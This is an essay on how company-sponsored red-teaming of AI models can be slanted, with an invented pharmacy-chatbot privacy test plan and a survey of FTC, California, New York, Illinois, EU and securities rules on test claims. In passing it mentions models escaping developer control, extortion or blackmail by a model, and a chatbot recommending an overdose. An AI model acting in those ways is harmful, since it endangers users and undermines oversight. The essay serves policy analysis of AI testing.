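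A sponsor can get around a plan in several ways. It can run the test in private first and register the plan only once it knows the result. It can set a pass mark that any product would meet, or register five plans and advertise only one. A public register with a numbered entry for every test would expose the plans it left out. Private rehearsals are harder to detect, although a tester could require the sponsor to declare earlier tests in writing.

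### Secrecy, discovery and checklists

Publishing some test details would help attackers or let developers train their models on the questions. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute advises being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. UK AISI also reported that participants in an international discussion left open what evaluators should share.

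Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing at several levels of detail. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The public version of the Evolv report left out the knife score, so an honest auditor could hardly have attested to it. If the test plan is dangerous to publish, a tester can publish its hash, as Anthropic did with its unpublished reports of software flaws, and reveal the plan to an accredited reviewer.

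Another objection is that discoveries can't be planned. A tester who notices something odd should follow it up, even if that means departing from the plan. Brundage and colleagues agree that loosely structured red-teaming is essential for finding new kinds of fault. Kalkar and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which testers can explore but report those findings separately from the planned ones. Unplanned findings shouldn't count towards a success rate, because the tester looked where faults seemed likely.

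The objection that rules turn testing into a checklist is harder to answer. Once a measure becomes a target, companies work on the measure instead of the safety it is meant to track. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that standards can take years to update while AI changes within months. They would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. But they also warn that loose standards allow companies to shop for a lenient auditor, so some rigidity is useful. Sponsored drug trials met the usual standards of method and still favoured the sponsor, so an AI test could also meet every requirement and still favour the company that sponsored it.

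### A plan for an invented chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain called Fernhill wants to put a chatbot in its app. The chatbot can look up prescriptions, and Fernhill needs to know whether one customer could use it to read another's records. Before the test, the tester publishes this plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fernhill will launch the chatbot only if it passes |
| Payment and selection | Fernhill pays a fixed £60,000. A trade body picks the tester at random from four qualified firms |
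| System | The version customers will use, with its filters on and no changes during the test |
| Attacker | A customer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and a free evening |
| Method | Fernhill adds records for 150 invented customers. Testers make up to 20 attempts to extract each record |
| Success | The chatbot reveals any detail from an invented record |
| Pass mark | No more than two of the 150 records leak |
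| End of test | Testers have used all their attempts on every record that has not leaked |
| Unplanned work | Testers spend two more days trying whatever they like, and report the findings separately |
| Publication | The tester publishes the result within 30 days, pass or fail. Fernhill may correct facts and ask the tester to withhold working attacks |

Because the customers are invented, the test endangers nobody's privacy. Testers can also check each reply against the record, so they don't need an AI judge.

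The pass mark comes from a calculation. Suppose this attacker could extract 5% of all such records, and treat the records as independent. The chance that two or fewer of the 150 leak is

0.95^150 + 150 × 0.05 × 0.95^149 + 11,175 × 0.05² × 0.95^148 ≈ 1.8%.

There are 11,175 ways to choose two records from 150. A chatbot this leaky would seldom pass. If the plan allowed three leaks, its chance of passing would rise to about 5.5%. The stricter limit of two also has a drawback, because a much better chatbot that leaks only 1% of records would fail about 19% of the time. Real leaks would probably come in clusters, so these figures are approximate.

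Now suppose three records leak, and one of the leaks reveals only a customer's home town. Fernhill argues that a town isn't medical information and shouldn't count. That would leave two leaks and a pass. Without a plan, the tester might have agreed, and the public would have read that the chatbot met its target. With the plan in place, the tester publishes this statement:

> Fernhill paid the tester a fixed £60,000 to find out whether customers could use its chatbot to read other people's records. A trade body chose the tester at random. The tester owns no shares in Fernhill and sells it no other services. Fernhill declared one earlier internal test but did not share the results. Three of 150 records leaked, which was enough for the chatbot to fail. Fernhill disputes one leak, which revealed only a home town. Without it, the chatbot would have passed. The tester has described the attacks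 to Fernhill but does not describe them here. In two days of unplanned work, the chatbot once recommended double the safe dose of a painkiller. The tester did not measure how often this happens. Fernhill corrected two facts in the draft and asked for no other changes.

Readers may reasonably side with Fernhill about the home town, and the statement gives them enough information to do so. They can also see that Fernhill did not share the results of its internal test.

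Fernhill could still repeat the test. If the true leak rate stayed at 5% and Fernhill ordered ten tests, each with new records, it would have about a 17% chance of passing at least one. The publication rule would reveal the failures if every tester followed it.

The painkiller dose is a more serious problem than the home town, but it had no effect on the verdict because Fernhill had set a pass mark for privacy and none for medical advice. If one fewer record had leaked, the chatbot would have passed, and Fernhill could have launched it under the plan without finding out how often it recommends an overdose.

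## Laws on safety claims and outside audits

Fernhill published its test plan voluntarily, and most of the proposals above depend on companies agreeing to them. Laws against deception, however, limit what companies can claim about a test, and disclosure laws require the largest developers to publish some of their results. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028.

### Evidence before the claim

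The ban on deceptive business practices that the FTC used against Evolv covers claims about AI products as it does claims about any other product. The FTC (1984) explained in its policy on advertising that a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that gathers evidence only afterward has still broken the law, though the FTC may consider that evidence when deciding whether to bring a case. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence and how much experts in the field think is reasonable. For claims about safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

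A company that mentions tests in its advertising must have at least the evidence it claims or implies it has. Suppose a company advertises that independent experts failed to break its chatbot in 1,000 attempts. Customers would probably assume that the experts attacked the version on sale and that no other round of testing went badly, so the company needs evidence for both.

A true report can still be deceptive. The FTC's policy (1983) covers omissions as well as false statements, if they are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. The classic example is the 4th Circuit's *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950). *Reader's Digest* had commissioned laboratory tests of cigarettes and reported that the differences between brands were too small to matter to a smoker's health. Old Gold tested lowest in nicotine and tars, and its maker advertised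 that result but left out the magazine's conclusion. The court upheld the FTC's order against the company, calling it "a well known method of deception" to tell less than the whole truth.

The test itself can also mislead. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled against a television commercial in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper softened with shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass sprinkled with sand. The court held that it was deceptive to make viewers think they were seeing a real test, even if the cream could do what the commercial claimed. By the same reasoning, a developer would take a legal risk if it demonstrated a chatbot with extra safeguards and let customers think it was the ordinary one.

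These rules apply less clearly to a system card or a research paper. A developer could argue that the document is research, not advertising, but that argument is much weaker once the developer's sales page quotes the document. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that has received its notice and knowingly does what the notice forbids.

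### A narrower FTC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its existing orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. The order had banned Rytr from offering to generate customer reviews, because users could have posted fake ones.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, that it knew customers would deceive anyone, or even that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and was now the commission's chair, had argued that the same theory would condemn pencil makers.

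The withdrawal makes little difference to slanted tests, because the case against Rytr concerned what users might do with its product, not what Rytr claimed about it. The FTC said in the same order that it would keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Ferguson said that month that AI companies "not infrequently" made "wildly inaccurate" claims.

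*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) lists several such cases. The one most relevant to testing involved Workado, which allegedly advertised its detector of AI-written text as suitable for ordinary writing, though the underlying model had been trained mainly to classify academic text. An FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss" (Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*). A good score on essays would not have shown that the tool worked on blog posts, just as a chatbot's resistance to typed prompts doesn't show that it can safely read email.

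In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems that developers steer away from accurate answers. DiResta explains that a wrong answer would not be deceptive by itself, but a company could deceive customers by misrepresenting how often wrong answers occur. A correction hidden in fine print would not undo the deception. If the FTC took the same view of red-teaming, a caveat in a technical appendix would not make up for a misleading headline. But the statement is only a proposal, and none of the cases DiResta describes involved a developer's red-team report. The FTC's order against Evolv, which covers claims about test results, is a closer precedent.

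### What the largest developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. For each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which they can do in a system card.

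The framework has to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment". Developers don't have to hire an outside tester, and one that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that.

The more useful provision against slanted reporting bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

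A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control. Extortion by a model acting alone is listed, but blackmailing one engineer would not cause enough harm to qualify. The homemade bomb in GAO's test isn't one of the listed weapons. A developer could therefore mislead people about either result without breaking this part of the law, although it clearly covers claims like Anthropic's that its models pose a low catastrophic risk.

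Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Legislators had planned to require independent audits starting in 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. They later dropped the requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

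A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where silence is safest, but weaker for test results, which large developers have to summarise anyway.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's wording, including the good-faith exception, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

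All three state laws forbid any frontier developer from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could break the ban without facing a civil penalty.

### Testing as a legal duty in Europe

The European Union requires testing as well as disclosure. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

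Article 55 doesn't require the testers to be outsiders. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 as one way to comply, commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early on and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few people can do the work.

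Signatories send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator can therefore see an unfavourable result that customers never learn about. The Act lets the Commission fine these providers from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be about 0.01% of a similar revenue.

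### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can make it read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

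These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor would still want to be rehired the next year. Illinois requires none of the remedies used in Gujarat, such as assigning auditors at random. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Those platforms also choose and pay their auditors, but they can't use a firm that sold them other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or one that has audited them for more than ten years in a row. The Illinois law has no such limits. It also seems to let individual auditors own shares in the developer if the report discloses the conflict.

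The auditor checks compliance with the law and is not required to attack a model. If a developer promised only a weak test in its framework, an auditor could correctly report that the developer had carried it out. But the audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements. If an auditor compared a full red-team report with the published summary and found that the developer had left out the bad results, the auditor would have to consider whether the omission was a material violation and, if so, report it. No other American law described here requires an outsider to look for this kind of omission.

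Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see that version. Such terms could let a developer withhold important evidence. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

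| Law | Outside testing or audit | What the public sees | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developer describes its own policy | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, with a more detailed framework | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
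| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, fines from August 2026 | Adversarial testing required; outside evaluators under the voluntary code | Summaries where needed, under the code | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Safety claims to investors

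Investors have stronger rights than any of these laws give the public. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. That September, as it prepared for the sale, it defended its safety record by pointing to its testing for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

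A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration filing, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, can bring its own case.

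Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. For example, a prospectus might say that outside reviewers agreed that a developer's catastrophic risk was low. If the reviewers had agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and had called the developer's evidence far from adequate, as METR did in October, investors would have a good argument that the statement was a half-truth. Investors would find it harder to challenge a phrase like "strongest safeguards", because courts often hold that no reasonable investor relies on vague praise.

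Before the sale, the commentary site The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because the warnings helped its brand. The site argued that a prospectus is different because the company can be liable for its contents. This is right about reassuring claims, but the incentive is less clear for alarming ones, since a company that has warned investors about a danger is better protected if it happens. The warnings in a prospectus can therefore be self-serving too, and a long list of them is weak evidence of candour. They can also mislead if the company describes something that has already happened as merely possible.

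Critics have also said that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his comments but stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM. The charge is mainly a judgement about the company's conduct, so no red-team result could confirm or refute it, and it doesn't make anything in a prospectus false. Statements about company policy are easier to check. Anthropic defended itself by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. An investor could compare any description of that policy in a prospectus with the policy itself.

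Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). But it is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

Securities law protects investors' money, so it covers a safety failure only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. Under Section 11, a buyer who paid the offering price also cannot recover anything while the shares are worth more than that price. The three state laws, by contrast, do not count a fall in share value toward the damage that can make an incident catastrophic.

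### Half of a red-team report

Suppose a large frontier developer called Halden hires a security firm to attack its new model. The testers make 300 attempts to get help with biological weapons through the ordinary chat window, and none succeeds. They then try the version that Halden sells to laboratories, and 45 of 100 attempts succeed. Halden announces on its website that "outside experts made 300 attempts to get help with biological weapons, and none succeeded". The statement is accurate, but Halden publishes nothing about the laboratory version.

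The FTC could argue that customers would take the sentence to describe the model as a whole, much as smokers took Old Gold's ranking to mean something for their health. It wouldn't have to prove that Halden meant to deceive anyone, but it would probably get an order rather than a fine. A competitor that lost sales could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising.

California's attorney general could argue that the sentence is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If the test was part of the assessments in Halden's framework, the attorney general could also argue that Halden had to summarise the results, including the 45 successes. Halden might reply that it had repaired the laboratory version before publishing and honestly considered the old figure irrelevant. Dated repair records would support that defence, but an email calling the figure embarrassing would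 weaken it. From January 2027, New York's attorney general could bring a similar case. In Europe, the Commission could demand both halves of the report. If Halden had put the sentence in a prospectus, investors who lost money could also sue.

If the second half had shown the model leaking customers' private messages, the state laws on catastrophic risk would no longer apply, and the FTC would be the most likely American enforcer. If Halden had made no public claim, the FTC would have much less to act on, but California would still require Halden to publish its summary.

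All of these enforcers would first have to learn that the second half exists. The Evolv drafts became public because the tester belonged to a public university, which had to answer a records request. Halden's security firm is private and has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious safety incidents if they report a violation, and lets them sue over retaliation. But California's legislators removed contractors from those protections, so the people who carried out the test would not be covered. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the attorneys general will probably have to learn about the second half from someone inside Halden.
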